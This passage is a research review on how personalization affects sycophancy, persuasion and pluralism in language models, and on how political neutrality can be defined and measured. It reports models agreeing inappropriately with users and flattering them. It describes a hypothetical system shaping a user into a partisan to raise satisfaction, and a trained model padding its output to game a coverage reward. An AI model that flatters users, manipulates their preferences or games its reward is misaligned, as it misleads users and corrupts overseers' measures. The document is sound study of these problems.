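Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how a user profile affects a finished model. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users and gave them to 14 models. Each message was designed to get a model to agree with something it should question. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than without any personal context.

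The profile must match the user, which suggests that its content matters, not just its presence. But the messages were tailored to the invented users, so a matching profile may also contain details that make a doubtful claim sound more plausible.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people instead. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent their everyday questions to a chatbot, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In every conflict, the forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault. Each model answered separately with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile made from that history.

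| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, a memory profile summarizing the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, although it can't contain more information than they do. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction matters more than the facts about the user. If so, developers could remove much of the effect by changing the instruction. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after a long conversation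 that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the apparent personalization may be due to the length of the conversation.

Other results point the opposite way. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen invented personas and had a language model compare each personalized answer with a generic one, so 50% would mean that personas made no difference. In the Reddit conflicts, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 64% of comparisons and more hedged in 68%, but the models blamed the user as much as they did without personas. On questions asking for personal advice, the personalized answer accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 27% of comparisons, so personas made models challenge the user more. On factual questions, personas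 didn't systematically increase sycophancy.

In debates, when a user disagreed with a position the model had argued for, the personalized reply was more open to the user's side in 73% of comparisons. In longer, ten-round debates, the one model tested abandoned its position more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, but not in response to a persona alone.

A profile reliably makes models warmer, but its effect on their conclusions depends on the model, the task and the instruction. The largest increases in wrongful agreement came from profiles that fit the user. Kelley and Riedl assigned personas at random, which may be why they found a change in tone but no change in blame.

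### Fewer views in each answer

Warmth isn't a problem for public debate if the answer still contains the other side's arguments. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) tests how well chatbots cover the range of opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups those that make the same point and uses a language model to check which ones a chatbot's answers cover. When the prompt revealed what the user believed, the answers covered fewer opinions, mainly because they left out opposing ones.

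The models also became worse at judging what other people think. In a follow-up check by Mundada and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions on the forum about a personal conflict. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt contained the user's belief. A user with a minority opinion could therefore see fewer counterarguments and misjudge how many people disagree.

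These results are limited evidence about everyday use. The language model that checks coverage agreed with human judges on 80% of a test set and tended to accept opinions that were only similar. PluralEval also measures coverage over several answers to the same prompt, while a user normally reads one. The prompt stated the belief outright, and a profile can have the same effect only if it reveals the belief or lets the model infer it.

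Jain and colleagues tested whether models tailor political explanations to beliefs inferred from a user's conversation history. They had two models explain a policy on each of ten US political topics, with and without a student's history, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own politics. On average, the history made no significant difference. But where a model could describe a student's politics accurately, the match was 0.25 to 0.5 points closer than where it couldn't. Tailoring political framing to a user thus seems to require guessing their politics correctly, and models will presumably guess better with longer histories.

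Narrower answers are easy to miss if developers check a model's output only in aggregate. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model can represent every view across its users while showing each user just one. Suppose 51% of users think students should pay for college, 49% think the state should, and a chatbot tells everyone they are right. An auditor who reads a random sample of the answers will find that they split roughly as public opinion does, although no user has seen an argument for the other side.

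### From agreeable answers to extreme attitudes

All of these experiments score what models write, so finding out whether people's attitudes become more extreme requires an experiment on people. Ideally, it would randomly give half the participants a chatbot with their own profile and the rest a shared one, and measure how far their opinions move from the middle of the scale over several months.

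Some findings make such an effect plausible. Kelley and Riedl cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they had behaved rightly and less willing to repair a conflict. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which people searched for information more selectively when they used language models for political explanations. However, neither result separates the effect of a user profile from that of an agreeable model in general, and feeling vindicated in a personal quarrel is very different from adopting extreme political views.

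Polarization also requires opposing groups to move apart. If one group averages 30 on a 100-point scale and the other 70, and flattering answers push each 5 points outward, the gap grows from 40 to 50. If the answers only make both groups feel more comfortable with their views, the gap stays at 40. A shared model that leans to one side could move both groups 5 points in the same direction, shifting the whole population without changing the gap. That is a different harm, and arguably harder to notice.

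### Does a profile make persuasion more effective?

The evidence on persuasion is very good, and it is reassuring about profiles but much less so about chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

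Conversations with the leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points, and personal data added very little to this. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers had also trained the model, or a reward model that chose its replies, on such data together with age, gender, party and other details. Across these methods, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did, and no single method added more than 1 point.

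| Change | Added effect on opinions, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |

The conversations with the most factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A fact-checker may be a user's best protection against such a model, and deleting the user's profile would do little to help.

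The experiment isolates the effect of information the model has before the conversation begins. Even without personal data, the model could read what participants wrote and respond to their particular doubts, which may partly explain why a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. An assistant could also learn much more from a year of someone's questions than from a few facts about a stranger, including which arguments have worked on that person before. The small effect is therefore strong evidence against fears of political microtargeting with demographic data, but weaker evidence against fears about a system that keeps learning about one person.

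These results also support the reply that a shared model influences people too. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. A company or government that wanted to shift opinion could do so almost as effectively with one model for everyone as with personalized models. But the models in these results were instructed to persuade, so the 9 to 12 points don't measure how much an ordinary assistant influences someone who asks it about taxes.

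### Raising the score by changing the user

In these experiments, somebody chose the target of the persuasion, but preference shaping can happen without anyone choosing a target. A system rewarded for satisfying a user can raise its score by giving the user what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

Suppose a user likes to hear both sides of an issue, and balanced answers satisfy them 70% of the time. One-sided answers satisfy them only 50% of the time at first, but after three months of such answers the user has taken a side, and one-sided answers then satisfy them 95% of the time. Averaged over a year, one-sided answers satisfy the user about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for balanced answers. A system trained to maximize satisfaction over the year would therefore learn to turn the user into a partisan. A system trained to maximize satisfaction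 with only the next answer would stay balanced, because balanced answers satisfy the user more often at the start.

Ordinary RLHF scores one response at a time, so it gives models little incentive of this kind. The incentive appears when developers reward something that builds up over time, such as how long people keep using the product. Gârbacea recommends learning continuously from signals that include engagement, but also lists filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation as real dangers of personalization, which are manageable in Gârbacea's view if the same safety limits apply to everyone. Those limits would have to cover one-sidedness as well as accuracy and harmful content, because a one-sided answer can be accurate and free of harmful content.

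Preferences can also drift when the model has no incentive to shift them. If a company refits a user's reward model every month, each new fit includes opinions that the previous month's answers helped form. A slight lean in the first month can then grow, even though each fit accurately reflects the user's choices.

Nobody has a neutral standard for judging the outcome. The curious user in January would think the year went badly, while the partisan in December is delighted with it. The goal can't be to preserve everyone's first opinions, because people should be able to learn and change their minds. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose distinguishing changes in a model's position that rest on reasons, such as new evidence or a previously overlooked value, from changes that rest only on pressure, and this distinction seems just as useful for users.

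People's immediate preferences can also conflict with their long-term goals. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios with this kind of conflict, such as a user who wants extreme workouts but also wants to avoid injury. Over ten rounds of pushback, the model increasingly gave in to the immediate preference, and it gave in more often when the user appealed to personal experience. A persona alone made no difference. Any reward based only on how people feel about the latest answer favors giving in to the immediate preference.

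### Politics inferred from ordinary questions

The students in Jain and colleagues' study mostly asked about writing, coursework, code, food and travel. From these conversations, GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. The models declined to guess about politics more often than about personality, but a company that wanted political profiles could presumably get them to decline less often.

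This creates a problem for consent. The students had agreed to take part in a study and could delete any exchange they didn't want researchers to have, which six of them did. A user who turns on a memory feature so that the assistant remembers a nut allergy has not obviously agreed to a political profile. Asking permission to store political statements wouldn't solve this, because the user may never have made any. EU data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of data that companies may generally process only with explicit consent or under a specific exception, but this rule is hard to enforce when nobody has written the opinion down.

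Personal reward models make this harder because one of their unnamed components might closely track political leaning without anyone at the company knowing. Leaving politics out of a written profile may not be enough either. When Kelley and Riedl gave one model only a user's demographic details, its replies to a disagreeing user were more open in 84% of comparisons, about as often as with a full persona.

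Wrong guesses about users also do harm. A model may treat someone as a conservative because they asked about farming, and give them tailored explanations that they didn't request and can't recognize as tailored.

### Users who want to be challenged

Defenders of personalization can reply that a personalized model needn't agree with its user. Some people want an assistant that argues with them, and a good personal reward model would learn this. In the results on personal advice, models with a persona questioned the user's framing more often, which shows that a profile can support disagreement.

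But this remedy works less well for the users who need it most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied whether the user seemed open to being contradicted. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 14% of messages from users who signaled high openness and 34% from those who signaled low openness. Kelley and Riedl likewise found that models yielded more to personas that seemed to prefer validation. If each user sets the amount of disagreement, those who are most certain of a mistaken belief will probably choose the least. One can defend that as their right, and it is hard to object on matters of taste, but on political questions the result also affects other people.

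### Can competition protect users?

The most ambitious defense of personalization comes from economics. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models several AI providers, none of which shares its users' goals, competing for a diverse population. Each provider commits to how its model will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, talks with its model and takes an action, such as buying a drug or voting for a candidate. Providers care about which actions users take. In the personalized version of the game, a provider can treat every user differently, while in the anonymous version it must treat them all alike.

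The main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. Each provider j's utility must be a sum of separate terms, one per user:

u_j = sum over i of λ_ji · F_ji(a_i, s) + constant,

where a_i is user i's action, s is the state of the world, and λ_ji ≥ 0 is how much the provider cares about that user. Each user's own utility must then be a combination of the same terms with weights w_ji that are not negative:

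u_i = sum over j of w_ji · F_ji(a_i, s) + constant.

So no single provider has to share the user's interests, but the providers' combined interests must match the user's. Suppose some patients need drug A and others need drug B. One provider profits only when patients who need A take it, and another profits only when patients who need B take it. Neither gains when the other's patients get the right drug, but their combined interests match those of a patient who wants whichever drug they need.

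Under this assumption, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the personalized game, each user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all providers share. If the two equations hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. The proof is by contradiction. If a user did worse, any provider could offer that user what the perfectly aligned provider would, and the user would switch. In equilibrium no provider gains from doing so, so none of the terms F_ji would go up on average. But the user's utility is a weighted sum of those terms, so it couldn't go up either, which contradicts the assumption that the user would do better with the perfectly aligned provider.

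The guarantee can fail under anonymity, which requires providers to treat all users alike. For example, two users need the same information, and two providers both have it. The first provider gains a little if user 1 learns the truth but loses twice as much if user 2 does, and the second provider has the opposite preferences. Under anonymity, both providers do best by staying silent, so neither user learns anything. If the providers can personalize, the first informs user 1 and the second informs user 2.

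The result refutes the view that personalization by self-interested companies must harm users, but it may not describe the actual market. The drug example shows how much depends on the assumption. If each company profits from every sale of its own drug, needed or not, no combination of their interests can distinguish a patient who needs A from one who needs B. The best approximation is then off by half the difference between the right and the wrong treatment. The guarantee is reduced by twice that error, which is the full difference, so it no longer assures the patient of anything.

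The model also rules out these dangers by assumption. Users have fixed utilities, so preference shaping can't occur. They choose the best provider and draw the right conclusions from what it tells them, so flattery doesn't fool them. Each user's utility depends only on their own action, so no one is worse off if their neighbors become extremists. Users also lose nothing by switching providers, although in practice someone who leaves an assistant after two years may lose its memory of them.

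Collina and colleagues tested Weak Market Alignment on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of several models approximated the groups' opinions better than any single model did, and the fit improved as they added models. Among the ideological groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to fit. However, the researchers define a group's utility from an answer as the share of the group that chooses it. By that measure, a model that tells people what their group already thinks serves them perfectly, so the test can't distinguish a market that serves users well from one that only flatters them.

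Another of their results, which may be more useful in practice, is that an anonymous model can do nearly as well as a personalized one by asking users at the start what kind of person they are and answering accordingly. In their theoretical model, users have no reason to lie about this. The result requires a stronger assumption, that providers' interests are positive combinations of users' interests. Such an assistant would adapt to what people choose to tell it, and the company wouldn't need to infer their politics or keep a profile.

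## What can it mean for a model to stay neutral?

A model that keeps no profile of its users still has to respond when someone asks whether the state should pay for college. Developers who want it to avoid both taking a side and echoing the user usually call this goal neutrality. They use the word for several different behaviors, though, and no model can show all of them at once.

### Eight behaviors under one name

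*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes eight techniques for approximating neutrality. The table shows the four that concern a single answer, applied to the college question.

| Technique | A possible answer | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't discuss political questions." | The user knows where they stand, and neither side gets an advantage from the wording | The user learns nothing |
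| Avoidance | "Students pay for college with savings, loans and grants." | The user gets some information without a verdict | The user may think the model misunderstood |
| Reasonable pluralism | "Supporters say everyone benefits from an educated public. Opponents say graduates earn more and should pay. Others would fund only poorer students." | The user sees the main positions and can choose | The answer is longer, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
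| Output transparency | "No, because graduates gain the most. This answer gives little weight to equal access." | The user gets a direct answer and a warning about its slant | The answer can still sway people who have read the warning |

An answer that only states a fact can still favor one position. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take the figure as a recommendation.

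Neutrality can also describe a whole system. Uniform neutrality means giving everyone the same answer, whatever the system knows about them. Reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's leaning, which is personalization. System transparency means publishing a system's known biases, perhaps on a label like those on packaged food. Neutrality through diversity relies on a market of models with different slants, which users can choose among as readers do with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues judged in 2025 that no such market existed yet, because most models leaned liberal.

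None of the eight techniques rated well on all five criteria (usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control). Whenever two users disagree, uniform neutrality requires giving both the same answer and reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones, so a model can't satisfy both.

A model can meet a definition of neutrality without being balanced. Uniform neutrality requires M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M(x | K) is the system's answer to question x given user information K, and L is different user information. A model that tells everybody that students should pay for college meets this definition. Avoidance requires a minimum distance from the answer the user would prefer, so an answer that flatly contradicts the user's opinion could also qualify.

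### Covering the views or matching their shares

Reasonable pluralism is close to what other researchers call Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of views that people reasonably hold. It is easy to confuse with a more statistical goal. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define distributional pluralism as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is how often the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is how often people in a chosen population g give it.

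Their example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. An Overton pluralist model describes all three positions in every answer. A distributional model produces an argument for a broad expansion 50% of the time and for no change 20% of the time. This is better suited to simulating a survey than to answering one resident's question.

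The two goals also require different decisions from developers. To cover the range of views, developers need a rule for which views are common or defensible enough to include, and a view held by 2% of people may get as much space as one held by 60%. Matching shares avoids that problem, but developers have to choose a reference population, and that choice can hide large errors. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers is badly wrong about both but still matches the overall 50–50 split.

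### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Philosophers argued about neutrality long before chatbots, mostly asking whether a state can be neutral among its citizens' ideas of a good life. John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that Rawls thought the three could not all be achieved at once and that neutrality of effect was impossible. Schools, for instance, influence which beliefs survive into the next generation, even if nobody designed them to favor any.

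Patten shows in *Liberal Neutrality* that a policy can be neutral in intention but not in effect. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church as the official religion because they expect this to make the state more stable, not because they think its teachings are true. They don't intend to favor any religion, but the policy plainly favors one. Patten therefore proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally.

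The same three standards apply to a chatbot. A company that bans questions about college funding only to avoid bad publicity is neutral in intention. If it instead has the model present the cases for and against public funding with equal care, it is neutral in treatment. But if most readers had never heard the case for public funding, the balanced answer could still move opinion toward it, so the answer would not be neutral in effect.

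Fisher and colleagues object to refusing to answer as a way of staying neutral, because inaction favors the stronger side. The argument goes back to an example by Alan Montefiore that Iwasa (2010) recounts in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for help. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this case to separate neutrality from fairness, since the father may be neutral but is unfair to the younger child. Read this way, the example gives a reason for not always wanting neutrality, but doesn't prove that neutrality is impossible.

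Raz's case for impossibility rests more on the choice of a baseline. During a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, Uruguay traded with neither side. Suppose it could have supplied a product that only one of them lacked. On the usual understanding, Uruguay stayed neutral because it sent nothing. But if withholding help counts as hindering, it hindered the side that needed the product. Raz held that neutrality can always be judged from several baselines with conflicting results, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the two sides could reasonably expect, and neither had counted on Uruguay's help. Iwasa answers that reasonable people's expectations differ too.

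Another argument is that there may be no position equally far from everyone's. In Iwasa's example, one person wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, so a state can treat them alike by providing 1. If a third person wants 1, providing that amount favors them, and no other amount is equally far from what all three want. Likewise, some people hold the moderate position on college funding and others reject it.

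Iwasa adds that the state could approach neutrality by providing an absurd amount, such as 1,000. The distances would then be nearly equal in proportion (1,004, 994 and 999), but everyone would be dissatisfied. A refusal has the same defect, so definitions such as maximum equal approval require opposing sides to approve of an answer equally and as highly as possible.

Raz's own definition is stricter still. Someone is neutral in the main sense only if they help or hinder the parties equally *because* that treats them equally. A reward model that ranks a compromise first under Borda's rule could be neutral only as a by-product of its raters' preferences, and it would stop being neutral if the raters changed.

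### Do degrees of neutrality rescue the aim?

Fisher and colleagues accept that full neutrality is impossible but quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree." On this view, developers can still make a model more neutral. Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that we cannot even approximate neutrality.

The two readings are compatible, because degrees of neutrality make sense only once somebody has chosen a baseline. Suppose 90% of the public holds one view on a contested matter and 10% holds the other. One baseline gives both views equal space, and another gives them space in proportion to their support.

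| Share of the answer given to the majority view | Distance from equal space | Distance from proportional space |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 40 points |
| 70% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 40 points | 0 points |
| 100% | 50 points | 10 points |

When the majority view gets between 50% and 90% of an answer, any change that brings the answer closer to one baseline takes it further from the other. But an answer that leaves out the minority view entirely is worse than a 90–10 answer by both baselines, so developers can remove some slants without settling which baseline is right. The argument that neutrality comes in degrees therefore supports the aim of reducing bias, but not a claim to have found *the* neutral answer.

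Dai and Xiao propose that developers keep several conflicting measures of neutrality, because each matches what some group means by the word. This works well for an audit, because auditors can report all the measures side by side, but it doesn't determine which answer a model should give.

Critics also object that a commitment to neutrality is itself partisan, since it favors people who value tolerance over those who don't. Patten replies that neutrality is a "downstream" value, which follows from other values that need not be neutral themselves. A country that stays out of its neighbors' dispute to keep a third country's friendship is still neutral in that dispute. For Patten, the underlying value is giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. This is a strong reason for neutrality, though other considerations can outweigh it. It is not a reason to be neutral toward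 views that would deny others the same opportunity.

Patten's argument concerns states, but a developer could reason in much the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) justifies even-handedness by respect for users' independence and their ability to form their own judgments. This justification makes the aim coherent, but it requires admitting that the aim rests on a particular set of values.

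### Recognizing a contested prompt

A system that treats contested prompts differently first has to recognize them. Developers can write a list of topics, train a classifier on examples, or look for disagreement in the raters' choices. An ordinary reward model is poorly suited to detecting disagreement, since two responses can get similar scores either because raters are indifferent or because they are divided.

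Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one. In the simplest version, the scores of response *a* follow a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). The probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training adjusts both μ and s to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the response. For a whole dataset, the measure is

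r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²).

It is near 1 when the responses themselves explain almost all the variation in scores.

On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had thus detected the mixture of instructions without any label for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to choose responses more cautiously, ranking them by the lowest 1% of their predicted scores. Under this ranking, a version of the method that spreads probability over a set of fixed scores ranked the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, about half the rate of the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell by only two points.

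That experiment mixed two sets of instructions, and a difference in instructions is easier to detect than a difference in convictions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. It used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

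| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, fitted to every rating | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Original distributional method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Version that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The improved versions also learn from ties and from how strongly raters preferred a response. Unlike the ordinary models, all the distributional models did better than guessing, but even the best is a weak detector.

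Raters often disagree for reasons other than values. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of divisive response pairs by hand and found that length was a cause in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth. One divisive prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Disagreements over refusals and safety, which come closest to a conflict of values, were less common. A system that presented several viewpoints whenever raters disagreed would therefore do so mostly on matters of taste. It would need another step to identify questions where values conflict.

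Comparisons also don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every μ and every s by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so that number could in principle differ from prompt to prompt. A rule such as "flag every spread above 2" would then mean little.

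Their solution is to add two absolute judgments of each response, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the scores at which those labels begin, and z₁ and z₂ the values of Φ⁻¹ for the shares of judgments above each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has a mean of about 1 and a spread of about 1. A response that 60% call acceptable and 40% call good has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of almost 2, so opinion on it is much more divided. In the experiments, however, the extra labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. If these models share a bias, the estimated spread will reflect it.

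Another limitation of a bell curve is that it has only one peak. If half the raters give a response 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, the matching curve peaks at 2, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a technique from image generation. The model refines random noise step by step into a score, and repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape.

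They compared its predictions with repeated human ratings of helpfulness. The model predicted separate clusters of scores for 37.6% of responses on which the ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those on which they differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The share rises with disagreement, but if a developer used the clusters to flag contested responses, people would have roughly agreed on about 47% of the flagged ones, given how common disagreement was in that dataset.

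Language models can also try to predict disagreement directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning improved these predictions in models trained with RLHF. It advises extra caution with models trained on tasks with checkable answers, because they may overlook disagreement.

Systems can also make the opposite mistake and treat a settled question as an open one. When Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its opinion on rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Fisher and colleagues had decided in advance that these questions needed no neutrality, as Patten's restriction would also suggest. This was a value judgment that they could not have made just by detecting disagreement.

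### Rewarding balance

Once a system recognizes a contested prompt, its training has to reward the behavior that developers want there. If developers left this to a general-purpose automatic judge, it would favor some kinds of neutrality over others. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs in which one response complied with a request, the other refused, and human raters disagreed. A language model acting as judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

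Anthropic describes neutral behavior in writing. Its character training uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and another is to discuss topics such as abortion and gun control without offering personal opinions. Anthropic also uses a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation, to tell it to prefer neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

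System prompts and training complement each other. A company can rewrite a system prompt quickly, while trained traits remain even when a business builds its own product on the model without that prompt. Anthropic reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof.

Written traits can also conflict with the system prompt. Anthropic tells the model in one trait that it is not its place to push people to challenge their perspectives, while the system prompt asks for multiple perspectives where there is no consensus. If a user says that students should obviously pay for college, an answer that includes the opposing case follows the prompt but arguably not the trait.

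Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, replace the verbal description with a number. They start from a large collection of everyday situations, each with a list of perspectives on it. A language model first learns from examples to write its answer in two parts, a list of perspectives and a readable summary. For each new prompt it then writes several answers, and each answer gets a reward with three parts:

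- up to 1.5 for coverage, based on the share of the reference perspectives that the answer's list includes
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, based on the share of its perspectives that are distinct from one another
- up to 0.2 for keeping to the format

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

To measure coverage, a second model scores how similar each perspective in the answer is to each reference. One vague sentence about fairness might resemble several references, so the method pairs a perspective with a reference only if each is the other's best match, then removes both from the pool. Without this rule, the trained model's average score on questions with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

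The uniqueness reward prevents another kind of cheating, in which the model pads its list to raise coverage. When Fu and colleagues left this reward out, answers kept getting longer. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the average score to 43.7.

The next table compares trained models with models explicitly instructed to present several views. The first score measures how well answers express the reference perspectives in the researchers' own test set. The second comes from OP-Bench, a separate benchmark of how well answers represent people's views.

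| Model | Own test set (0–100) | OP-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly works, and the trained models presented several views without being told to. On the researchers' own test, even the smallest model in the table beat GPT-5.4. On OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored higher than both trained models, and training had raised the smallest model's score by only 0.033. Much of the improvement on the first test may therefore come from learning what that test's reference perspectives look like.

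Those references are the method's weak point as a definition of balance. Another language model generated them, and although people from varied backgrounds reviewed them, Fu and colleagues warn that they may favor the values of majority groups. The researchers also had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five, so even a question on which people hold only two views would get at least five.

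Coverage then counts each reference equally, regardless of how many people hold it or how good the evidence for it is. Suppose four of the five references on college funding are different reasons for the state to pay, and one is a reason for students to pay. An answer that omits the only opposing view still covers 80% of the list, the same as one that omits a supporting reason. A view missing from the list adds nothing to coverage, even if millions of people hold it. The model learns to be balanced relative to the list, but training doesn't test whether supporters and opponents of public funding would both call its answers fair.

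## Do people on opposing sides accept models' answers as neutral?

Researchers can test whether an answer about college funding is fair to both sides by showing it to people who want the state to pay and people who want students to pay, and asking each group what they think of it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 US political issues in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They also used this idea to define neutrality as maximum equal approval, and released their data as PARETO.

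### Equal approval is not enough

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of response y, on a scale from 0 to 1. To rule out answers that both sides dislike equally, such as refusals, the definition first discards every response that some other response beats, meaning that the other one gets at least as much approval from both sides and more from one of them. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral response is then

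y* = the response in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Suppose five answers to the college question get the following approval.

| Answer | Want students to pay | Want the state to pay | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Vague summary of both cases | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Detailed summary of both cases | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Case for students paying | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 | Yes |
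| Case for the state paying | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 | Yes |

The refusal and the vague summary have the smallest gaps, but both sides prefer the detailed summary to either, so neither is on the frontier. Of the three answers on the frontier, the detailed summary has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one.

When researchers have only a few answers to choose from, their choice can depend on whether they minimize the gap between the two sides' approval scores, minimize the ratio or maximize the lower score. For example, if one answer gets 0.66 and 0.60 and another gets 0.62 and 0.70, the first has the smaller gap, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.62 rather than 0.60. If answers could vary smoothly, all three methods would pick the same one. The frontier would cross the line of equal approval exactly once, because along the frontier one side's approval can rise only when the other's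 falls.

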